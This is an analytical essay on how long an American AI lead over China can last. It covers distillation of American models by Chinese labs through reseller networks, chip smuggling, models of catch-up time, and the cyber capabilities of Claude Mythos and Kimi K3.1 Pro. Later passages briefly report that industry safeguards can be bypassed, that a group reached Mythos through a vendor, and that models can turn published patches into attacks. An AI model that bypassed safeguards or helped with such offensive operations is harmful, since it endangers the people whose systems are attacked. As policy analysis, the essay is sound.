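The three agencies also state that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry reported in September (*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Moonshot denies that K3 is a copy. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, credits the model's design, which Moonshot says lets K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 (李, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, 2026).

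K3 came out at most about six weeks after Fable 5, which left Moonshot little time to collect data from that model, train on it and test the result. For this reason, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 in public, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers complained that the accusers had shown no evidence. However, Li (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* that some Chinese developers doubt the official story of home-grown innovation. Moonshot may well have learned from the older Claude and GPT models on the agencies' list, since the dates don't rule that out.

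A better test would be to cut off access and see how much the Chinese laboratories slowed down. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, expects that this would not hamper them massively. The blog Interconnected predicts a temporary setback, worst for the independent laboratories, because large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Anthropic attributes Chinese progress "in significant part" to extraction from American models, and CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers keep what they gain from each generation of models they distil. Both sides could be right, because a laboratory that loses access keeps what it has learned but must find the next advance itself.

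Nobody has run this test, and it would be hard to. Chinese developers reach American models through resellers, and Anthropic found one network that controlled more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Companies may be able to stop direct attacks, but they have no good way to stop a rival from buying other people's conversations with their models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

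### Chips and stolen secrets

Smuggled and rented chips also help a follower by letting it do more of its own research. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese developers therefore want American chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. This is legal, because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap by 369 votes to 22, but by May the Senate had not passed it.

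How much compute China gets in these ways is uncertain, even for legal sales. Dotterrer treats the White House's December 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip as a serious loss of American advantage. But Graylin reports that China requires its companies to get approval before buying the chip, and that remarks by the American Commerce Secretary suggested Nvidia had sold none.

Theft could close the gap fastest. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate, listed hacking and disloyal employees among the ways Chinese companies could obtain models, training data and algorithmic secrets. No public source shows that China has stolen a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters). However, the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and volunteers produced improved versions within weeks. A thief with enough chips could run a stolen model at once, but would not necessarily know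 how to build the next one.

### A formula for catch-up time

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a follower's progress as the sum of its own research and spillover. Gan assumes that the follower's research improves its models at a speed *a* and that spillover closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap *G* each month, so the follower's total speed is *a* + δ*G*.

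If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed:

d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + δ*G*)

Starting from a gap of *G*₀, the gap after *t* months is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*

Here *u* is the ratio of spillover to own research on the day the leader halts, so spillover supplies *u*/(1 + *u*) of the follower's progress on that day. If the follower was keeping pace until then, the calendar lag was *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves only *u*:

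catch-up time / lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

This ratio is close to 1 when there is little spillover and rises as spillover becomes more important. Gan assumes a lag of about 6 months and a catch-up time of about 12 months, which gives a ratio of 2. That requires *u* ≈ 3.9, meaning that spillover supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress.

Suppose again that the leader improves by 2 points a month. The follower is 6 months, or 12 points, behind. Gan's ratio then implies that its own research adds 0.4 points a month and that spillover closes 13 percent of the gap each month. After the leader halts, the follower slows down:

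| Months after the halt | Gap (points) | Own research (points a month) | Spillover (points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months. Closing the rest takes another six months because little is left to copy and the follower's own research is slow.

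Gan calculated the 80 percent spillover from the lag and catch-up time in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development. Gan calls these inputs illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. With the same catch-up time, a 4-month lag implies 94 percent spillover and an 8-month lag implies 58 percent. Epoch AI's measured average lag of 7 months would imply about 70 percent.

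Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as compute grows and AI models improve, also gives catch-up times for followers that start 6 months behind and rely less on spillover.

| Spillover's share of the follower's progress | Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's at the same capability | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
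| none | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| none, with as much compute as the leader | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

If the United States halted AI development, Chinese laboratories would catch up in little more time than they now lag behind, provided they rely as little on American ones as their defenders believe.

The first row's research speed of 0.13 is probably too low for China. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country would need only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute to reach that speed. Dan Wang estimates that the United States has seven times as much compute as China, which gives China 14 percent of the leader's compute and a speed of 0.38. That speed falls between the second and third rows and implies a catch-up time of about 8 months. If the American advantage is elevenfold, as Anthropic expects under stricter export controls, catching up would take nearer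 9 months. Both estimates assume that Chinese researchers use their compute as well as American ones do, but they make 8 or 9 months a more plausible guess than 12.

### When a slower leader is overtaken

A leader may want to slow down without stopping. If it advances at a speed *v*, the gap changes by *v* − *a* − δ*G* each month and settles where these terms cancel out, at

*G*\* = (*v* − *a*) / δ

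The follower eventually overtakes the leader if its own research moves faster than the leader does. Otherwise it never overtakes, because spillover disappears as the two draw level.

In the example, a leader that halves its speed to 1 point a month stays ahead, but the gap shrinks from 12 points towards 4.5. If the leader later halts, the follower then catches up in just under 7 months instead of 12. A leader that slows to 0.2 points a month, half the speed of the follower's own research, loses its lead after about 16 months.

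In Gan's full model, the leader can stay ahead while spending less than 1 percent of its compute on making models more capable, compared with 50 percent at full speed. This threshold depends on the same low estimate of the follower's own research. With Wang's compute ratio, it would be about 7 percent. The leader could still slow down a lot, but near the threshold it would have almost no time to react if the follower sped up.

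### Whether a lead can last

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri attacks the "durable lead assumption", his term for the idea that a country can gain a lasting advantage by dropping safety rules and moving faster. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Dotterrer agrees that no country can keep AI's main ideas to itself and argues that advantage will go to whoever puts them to use fastest. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where the physics is in textbooks but enriched uranium is hard to get.

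Percentages of this kind measure a lead poorly, but forecasts have erred in the same direction. According to Fortune (2026), many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected a Chinese model as strong as K3 to arrive about six months later than it did. Still, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. American companies lose each advantage within months, but so far they have replaced it in time to stay ahead.

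Gan's equation helps to separate these two kinds of durability. With the figures in the example, half of any extra gap from a temporary burst of speed disappears in about 5 months. Abiri is therefore right that a country makes a bad trade if it permanently gives up a safety rule for one such burst. A permanent increase in the leader's speed widens the capability gap but lengthens the lag only slightly. If the leader doubled its speed to 4 points a month, the gap would eventually grow from 12 points to 27, but the lag would rise only from 6 months to 6.8, because a wider gap gives the follower more to copy.

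To lengthen the lag substantially, the leader has to reduce spillover. Anthropic argues that stopping distillation and closing the loopholes in chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The table applies the constant-speed equation to this claim, starting from a 6-month lag. It compares a follower that now gets 80 percent of its progress from spillover with one that gets 40 percent.

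| Permanent cut in spillover | Lag after two years, 80% case | Lag after two years, 40% case | Eventual lag in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10.8 months | 9.3 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters | 15.9 months | 11.9 months | 24 months |
| All | 25.1 months | 15.6 months | grows without limit |

A 12-month lead by 2028 is possible on these assumptions, but only if spillover immediately falls by more than half. Stopping distillation would achieve this only if distillation accounted for most of the spillover, which is doubtful because Chinese researchers can also read papers, hire people and study what American products do. A 24-month lead would require stopping almost all spillover, even in the more favourable case. Chip controls would help. If they halved the follower's own research, cutting spillover by three-quarters would produce a lag of 18 months instead of 12 in the 40 percent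 case. They might also reduce spillover, since a follower needs chips to test what it copies and train on it.

The benefit is smaller for a leader that closes the channels only when it halts, because the gap has had no time to widen and the follower still does the last part of the work itself. Gan finds that halving the spillover rate at that point would add 2.9 months to a 12-month catch-up time, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would add 1.5 months. A leader that wants a long pause would have to secure its models and research well before the pause begins.

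## Whether a lead grows on its own

The equations for catch-up time assume the leader chooses its speed. Under recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI, speed would also depend on capability, so the country with the better model would improve faster. Having more chips could have a similar effect, because it allows more experiments.

### How months could be enough

Aschenbrenner gave this argument its best-known form in 2024. Situational Awareness mostly discusses longer leads. He writes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could matter as much as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of months could be enough only if there is an "intelligence explosion", rapid progress that begins once AI can do AI research. During such an explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level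 systems from substantially superhuman ones. Even before they were widely deployed, the superhuman systems might be able to shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking.

This argument doesn't require the calendar lag to grow. If both countries went through the same acceleration a few months apart, the capability gap would still widen.

Gan models such a period. It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability *F* runs from 0 to 1 between these two points. Following an example by the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that a leader at full speed needs 18 months to cover this range. The leader's speed at month *t* is

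d*F*/d*t* = 0.0123 × 10^*F* × 2^(*t*/12)

The factor 10^*F* is the help that researchers get from AI, which makes research ten times as fast by the end. The last factor comes from compute, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, this doubles the speed only once a year. Solving the equation gives

*F*(*t*) = −log₁₀(1.492 − 0.492 × 2^(*t*/12))

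The table uses this curve to show the gap between the leader and a follower that goes through the same acceleration three or six months later. All figures are percentages of the whole range.

| Month | Leader's progress | Gap with a 3-month lag | Gap with a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 29 | 12 | 20 |
| 15 | 49 | 20 | 32 |
| 18 | 100 | 51 | 71 |

The leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the range and 3 months to cover the second, so a follower three months behind is only halfway through the range when the leader reaches the end. By then the leader's models make its research ten times as fast as at the start, while the follower's models make its research only about three times as fast.

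Gan assumed this curve rather than fitting it to data. The final gap depends less on how long the acceleration takes than on how much AI helps research. If the same acceleration took 36 months instead of 18, a six-month lag would still lead to a final gap of 60 percent of the range. If AI gave no help and only compute grew, a three-month lag would lead to a final gap of 25 percent instead of 51.

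The follower in this example starts six months behind the leader and reaches the end of the range still six months behind. Recursive self-improvement makes the leader's exclusive period more valuable but does not lengthen it.

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also combines a short lag with very high stakes. In its scenario, China steals American algorithms and finished models but remains three to six months behind the United States through 2028. The group nevertheless thinks small differences in how strictly the United States enforces its chip controls could decide which country dominates the future.

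### Why a compute advantage might compound

Anthropic argues that a lead can also grow through compute, because "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find more ways to improve its models for a given amount of compute. Better models then do more of the research, which speeds up the next improvements. This reasoning underlies Anthropic's forecast, made in May 2026, that the right policies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". In its favourable scenario for 2028, the lead is that long and still growing, and China doesn't match that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030.

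The size of the American advantage in compute is uncertain. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, which Parrack wrote for the research group Forethought in October 2026, puts the ratio at about 9 to 1. Parrack says that even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers.

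More compute doesn't speed up research in proportion. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The figure fits a simple rule in which research speed depends equally on compute for experiments, *C*, and on researchers' labour, *L*:

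research speed ∝ √*C* × √*L*

If two laboratories have equally productive staff and one has 3.5 times the compute, its research is √3.5 ≈ 1.87 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the compute ratio because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and because extra chips go to less promising ideas. By the same square-root rule, a 9-to-1 ratio would make research 3 times as fast, and the 11-to-1 ratio that Anthropic expects under stricter controls would make it 3.3 times as fast.

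This rule may understate the value of chips once AI does much of the research, because the leader can then use them to run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Parrack likewise expects compute to speed up research more as AI improves. Under the formula, if the leader had 3.5 times as many of both, its research would be 3.5 times as fast. That is probably too high, because adding researchers to a project doesn't speed it up in proportion.

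The national ratio overstates any one American laboratory's advantage in compute, because American chips are spread among many companies. The AI Futures Project estimated that even Google had only about 15 percent of the world's total. If China pooled two-thirds of its own 15 percent in a single national project, the leading American company might have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as that project, and its research would be 20 to 40 percent faster.

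A compute ratio can also be converted into a time lag. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, Parrack's ratio puts China's compute about 19 months behind that of the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years. But the best Chinese models of mid-2026 were only five to six months behind, so spillover and the scattering of American chips seem to have cancelled most of the advantage. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is about how far China would trail if its models lagged as much as its compute.

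### A follower accelerates too

A follower's AI also speeds up its research, and its compute also grows. The next table extends Gan's equations to a follower that starts six months behind and races at full speed. It shows where the follower stands 18 months later, when the leader reaches the end of the range.

| Follower's compute, relative to the leader's | Spillover | Final capability gap (share of the range) | Final calendar lag |
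|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 39% | 1.9 months |
| Half | None | 71% | 6 months |
| One-ninth | None | 93% | 13 months |
| One-ninth | Continues at the rate that had kept the lag at six months | 66% | 5 months |

With equal compute, the follower's lag shrinks from six months to two. Compute keeps growing, so the follower has more of it at each level of capability than the leader had when it reached that level. A head start therefore doesn't grow on its own. With half the leader's compute, the follower has exactly what the leader had six months earlier, so it stays six months behind.

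The lag grows only when the follower has less than half the leader's compute and can't copy the leader. With a ninth of the compute and no spillover, the lag rises to 13 months, near the bottom of Anthropic's range. If spillover continues, the lag shrinks slightly, but the capability gap still grows from 6 to 66 percent of the capability range.

Anthropic is right that a compute advantage can compound, but only if the leader can stop its methods from leaking. That might become easier as AI does more of the research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warns that a laboratory's internal models could become far more capable than those it offers to the public. Followers couldn't distil these internal models, because distillation requires access to a model's outputs.

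But the AI Futures Project thinks algorithmic secrets are inherently hard to keep, and that this is why all the large developers are within about a year of one another. A severe crackdown would drive away many researchers, who would quit if they had to work on an isolated military base without telephones. Aschenbrenner worries about theft of the models themselves. If China stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion. It might go through it faster than the United States if it took fewer precautions, and the United States would then lose its lead when the lead mattered most.

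### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

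The doubling is a rough estimate. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the pace had risen by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the doubling but concedes that public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after it. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

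IFP notes, however, that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

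DeepMind's statements are compatible if improvements are becoming harder to find, because AI could then be contributing a great deal while only keeping progress at its old pace. IFP similarly suggests that even full automation of AI research might only continue the present trend.

Whether progress comes from algorithms or compute also matters, because an algorithm is easier to copy than a data centre. Anthropic argued in a May paper that most gains in AI had historically come from using more compute. In December its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms had dominated in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A Chinese laboratory that learned the methods would therefore need less compute to match these models than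 the size of American data centres suggests. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports Anthropic's argument that a country with more chips will discover more algorithms.

So far, faster research at one American company hasn't visibly lengthened the US lead over China. Among public models, China's lag in mid-2026 was, if anything, slightly shorter than in earlier years. The constant-speed equation for catch-up also predicts that the lag will change little as long as spillover continues.

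### What slows the feedback

AI has to make researchers much more productive to speed up progress only a little. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more productive they must become. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

Progress in AI comes from training compute and from better software. If software supplied half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software supplied two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes. Research also requires experiments, so under the square-root rule labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive (2² to 3²). After several months of faster progress, the easier improvements are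 gone, and Cotra guesses that labour now has to be about 10 times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

A tenfold gain in labour has thus produced a twofold gain in progress. Whether progress can keep accelerating on its own depends on whether AI improves faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency requires twice as much research as the last. If each doubling also triples the amount of research that AI and people can do in a month, the next will take two-thirds as long. Successive doublings would take 12 months, 8 months and just over 5 months, and infinitely many would fit into 36 months, though in reality some other limit would intervene first. But if each doubling raised research capacity only 1.6 times, successive doublings would take 12, 15 and 19 months, and progress would slow down even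 though AI kept getting better at research.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which favours the first case for now. Cotra warns that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But extrapolation is least reliable for the kind of work that AI hasn't yet taken over. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work, which includes choosing a research direction.

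Some evidence suggests that AI can exercise research judgement. IFP cites an experiment at Anthropic in which models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 percent. If judgement remains a human task, though, people will limit the speed of research no matter how fast AI writes the code.

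A shortage of compute for experiments would limit even perfect AI researchers. The AI Futures Project estimates that if a laboratory's research workforce grew a thousandfold, with each AI worker as productive as the best human, progress would speed up only 25 times, close to the 32 times that the square-root rule gives. This is a severe limit, but it doesn't defeat Aschenbrenner's argument, because a six-month lead at that speed would contain more than 12 years of progress at today's pace.

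### When six months would be overwhelming

METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at twice the old rate, so six months now bring as much progress as a year did before. A lead of that size is useful, but American companies have already held and lost similar leads. Six months would separate two very different kinds of AI only if progress became many times faster and AI kept improving faster than research got harder.

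The lead would also have to last until then. On Gan's curve, a six-month lead produces a gap of 20 percent of the range after a year and 71 percent after 18 months. If the rival catches up at month 15, the leader gets almost none of the benefit. The leader would therefore have to protect its models and methods throughout the acceleration, or have enough extra compute to make up for what leaks.

The leader would then have to use its advantage quickly. If progress levels off at the end of the range, the rival reaches the same level within about six months. If progress continues to accelerate, the capability gap stays wide, but the rival still gets each capability six months later. In both cases the leader has about six months to do something its rival can't later reverse, minus any extra time it takes to turn the model into a usable effect. Reaching AGI first doesn't guarantee that such an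 action exists. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers.

Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as a bet that progress won't accelerate in this way. China accepts models one or two years behind America's and plans to make up for the lag by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. The bet fails if American models reach superintelligence while Chinese ones are still approaching it.

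Researchers disagree about how likely that is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The chance that such an explosion happens before 2029 and also turns a six-month American lead into dominance over China must be lower than 20 percent, because the United States would still have to keep its methods secret and find a decisive use for them in time.

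## How much a few months matter in cyber operations

AI probably becomes useful fastest in cyber operations. A company or spy agency can use a new model on existing software the day it arrives, whereas a new weapon has to be manufactured first. If a lead of six to nine months helps a state at all, it should help here. Claude Mythos Preview is the best case to study because the start of the American lead and its approximate end are public knowledge.

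### Who had Mythos Preview first

According to Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the preceding weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

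Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

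The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. UK AISI's tests suggest that Mythos was a real advance, but that OpenAI soon matched it. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and by 30 April OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic's lead over OpenAI thus lasted only a few weeks, less time than the American lead over China.

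### How long China took to match it

| Date in 2026 | Event | Months since first known use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff are using Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing | 1.4 |
| 30 April | UK AISI reports that GPT-5.5 is nearly as good | 2.1 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations | 3.2 |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreigners from the successor, Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables it for everyone | 3.5 |
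| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3, which completes the 32-step attack once in ten attempts | 4.7 |
| October | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro | 7 to 8 |
| November | Moonshot publishes K3.1 Pro's weights | 8 to 9 |
| 8 December | UK AISI reports that K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Mythos 5 | 9.4 |

Claims that China had caught up began in June. The Chinese security company 360 announced what it called a domestic answer to Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Security researchers judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as good as Mythos at some kinds of bug-finding but behind American models in other areas, as ChinaTechNews reported in *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026).

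Broader tests didn't support this. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on long attacks. Kimi K3 got further in July, reaching step 17 of a 32-step attack on average in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, but the best American models reached step 28 or 29.

The first good evidence of a match came in December. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than earlier ones. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never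 did. Neither model broke into the hardest network. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two, but nothing in these results suggests that K3.1 Pro is behind.

Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, so K3.1 Pro had presumably matched Mythos Preview by October. That is a lag of seven to eight months from the first known use, or six to seven from the announcement. On 5 May, Amodei predicted that Chinese models would equal Mythos in six to 12 months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. That meant between November 2026 and May 2027, so Moonshot was slightly earlier than he predicted. scaling01's trend line had pointed to March 2027, though for general ability rather than cyber skills.

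The exclusive period also depends on how long each side takes to put a new model to work. Anthropic found its first thousands of flaws within about six weeks of the first known use. If Chinese agencies take as long with K3.1 Pro, the exclusive period equals the lag, seven to eight months. If they can use it on the day of its release, the period is about six to seven months.

These figures may be too low, because UK AISI's December comparison covers network attacks but not every skill that made Mythos notable. It leaves out building browser exploits, for example, at which Kimi K3 had trailed badly in July. The Decoder suggests that such skills are harder to distil. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so the answers rarely appear in data that a rival collects from Claude. The measured lags provide some support for this. Barry puts GLM-5.3 6-7 months behind on Epoch AI's cyber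 index (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), while Raschka (2026) puts K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on general scores (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The comparison is loose, however, because the two lags are for different models.

The figures may also be too high, because a rival can use the leader's own models. By July, four publicly released American models had completed the 32-step attack in tests with their safeguards switched off. A Chinese agency that got round those safeguards wouldn't have needed a Chinese model. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that people can bypass every safeguard in the industry for some requests. At least one group also gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to the online journal Just Security. A leader that wants an advantage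 of several months therefore also has to control access to its own models.

Anyone can now download K3.1 Pro, so others besides China have the capability too. The model refused none of UK AISI's tasks and cost about $42 per successful attack. American models have meanwhile improved, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have broken into the network that K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to breach. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's frontier in 2027.

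### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic reported that Firefox's developers, using Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, writes the fixes itself and sends them directly to users, so it can remove flaws soon after finding them.

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, was much slower. Volunteers maintain a lot of it. Anthropic's update of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives figures for more than 1,000 projects:

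| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flags them | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic check them | 1,752 |
| The checks confirm them as that severe | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reports them to maintainers | about 530 |
| Maintainers fix them | 75 |

A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Many of the reports were recent, so the number of fixes was bound to rise. But five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck still counted only 202 fixes, or 0.8 percent of all findings of any severity.

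War on the Rocks, a defence publication, calls a similar figure a stark indictment of how the industry discloses flaws. But the percentage understates how fast maintainers work, because Anthropic had told them about only a tenth of the flaws. They had fixed about 9 percent of the 2,300 they knew about, excluding withdrawn and duplicate reports. That is still low, although some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

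A seven-month lead is easily long enough to deal with one flaw. Writing a fix takes two weeks, and finders by convention wait about another 45 days before publishing details so that users can install it. Dealing with all the flaws would take much longer. Anthropic passed on about 500 findings a month, and at that pace it would need more than four years to report all 26,000 or so. Reporting just the 3,900 open-source flaws that it expects to be truly serious would take about eight months, roughly the whole lead, and maintainers would still have to fix them.

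A published fix protects only the people who install it. It can increase the risk to everyone else, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes tests in which Mythos turned published fixes into working attacks. An organisation that tests updates for a month before installing them is now exposed for most of that month.

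Control of the code mattered more than the choice of model. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker but generally available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws, ten times as many as VulnCheck counted for Glasswing in five months. They were mostly fixing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade a volunteer to do it. The flaws in the two totals may not be equally serious, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a state gets more security from many organisations that can fix flaws than from a few with the best tool for finding them.

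Some defenders also got a shorter head start. Power, water and healthcare were poorly represented among the first partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced new partners from these industries on 2 June, four to five months before K3.1 Pro appeared. On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos 5 and the public model Fable 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for everyone, though its older models stayed available. The administration was still debating how to release the two models on 23 June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The order therefore left American defenders without their newest model for at least 11 days of the lead.

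### What an attacker keeps

An attacker's gains from a short lead can outlast it, because a later patch doesn't return stolen files or remove an intruder. China Books Review's *Before parity* cites China's record of espionage and planting cyberweapons in advance as a reason for distrust.

The United States may have used its lead in this way. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, cites reports from June that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive operations, presumably against China and Iran. If the reports are right, offensive use began less than four months after the first known use. Nobody has published what the operations achieved. According to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Mythos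 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in September as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities but didn't allege that anyone had used them against China. The lack of an accusation proves little, since victims of espionage often don't know about it or prefer not to say.

Knowing about a flaw is worth much less once the lead ends, because a rival with an equal model can search its own systems and fix what it finds. The leader therefore has to use the flaws it has kept secret while it is ahead, or lose many of them. It also has to choose between attack and defence, because both countries run much of the same software. When Glasswing fixes a flaw in Linux or Firefox, American spies can no longer exploit it in China, at least where Chinese users have installed the update.

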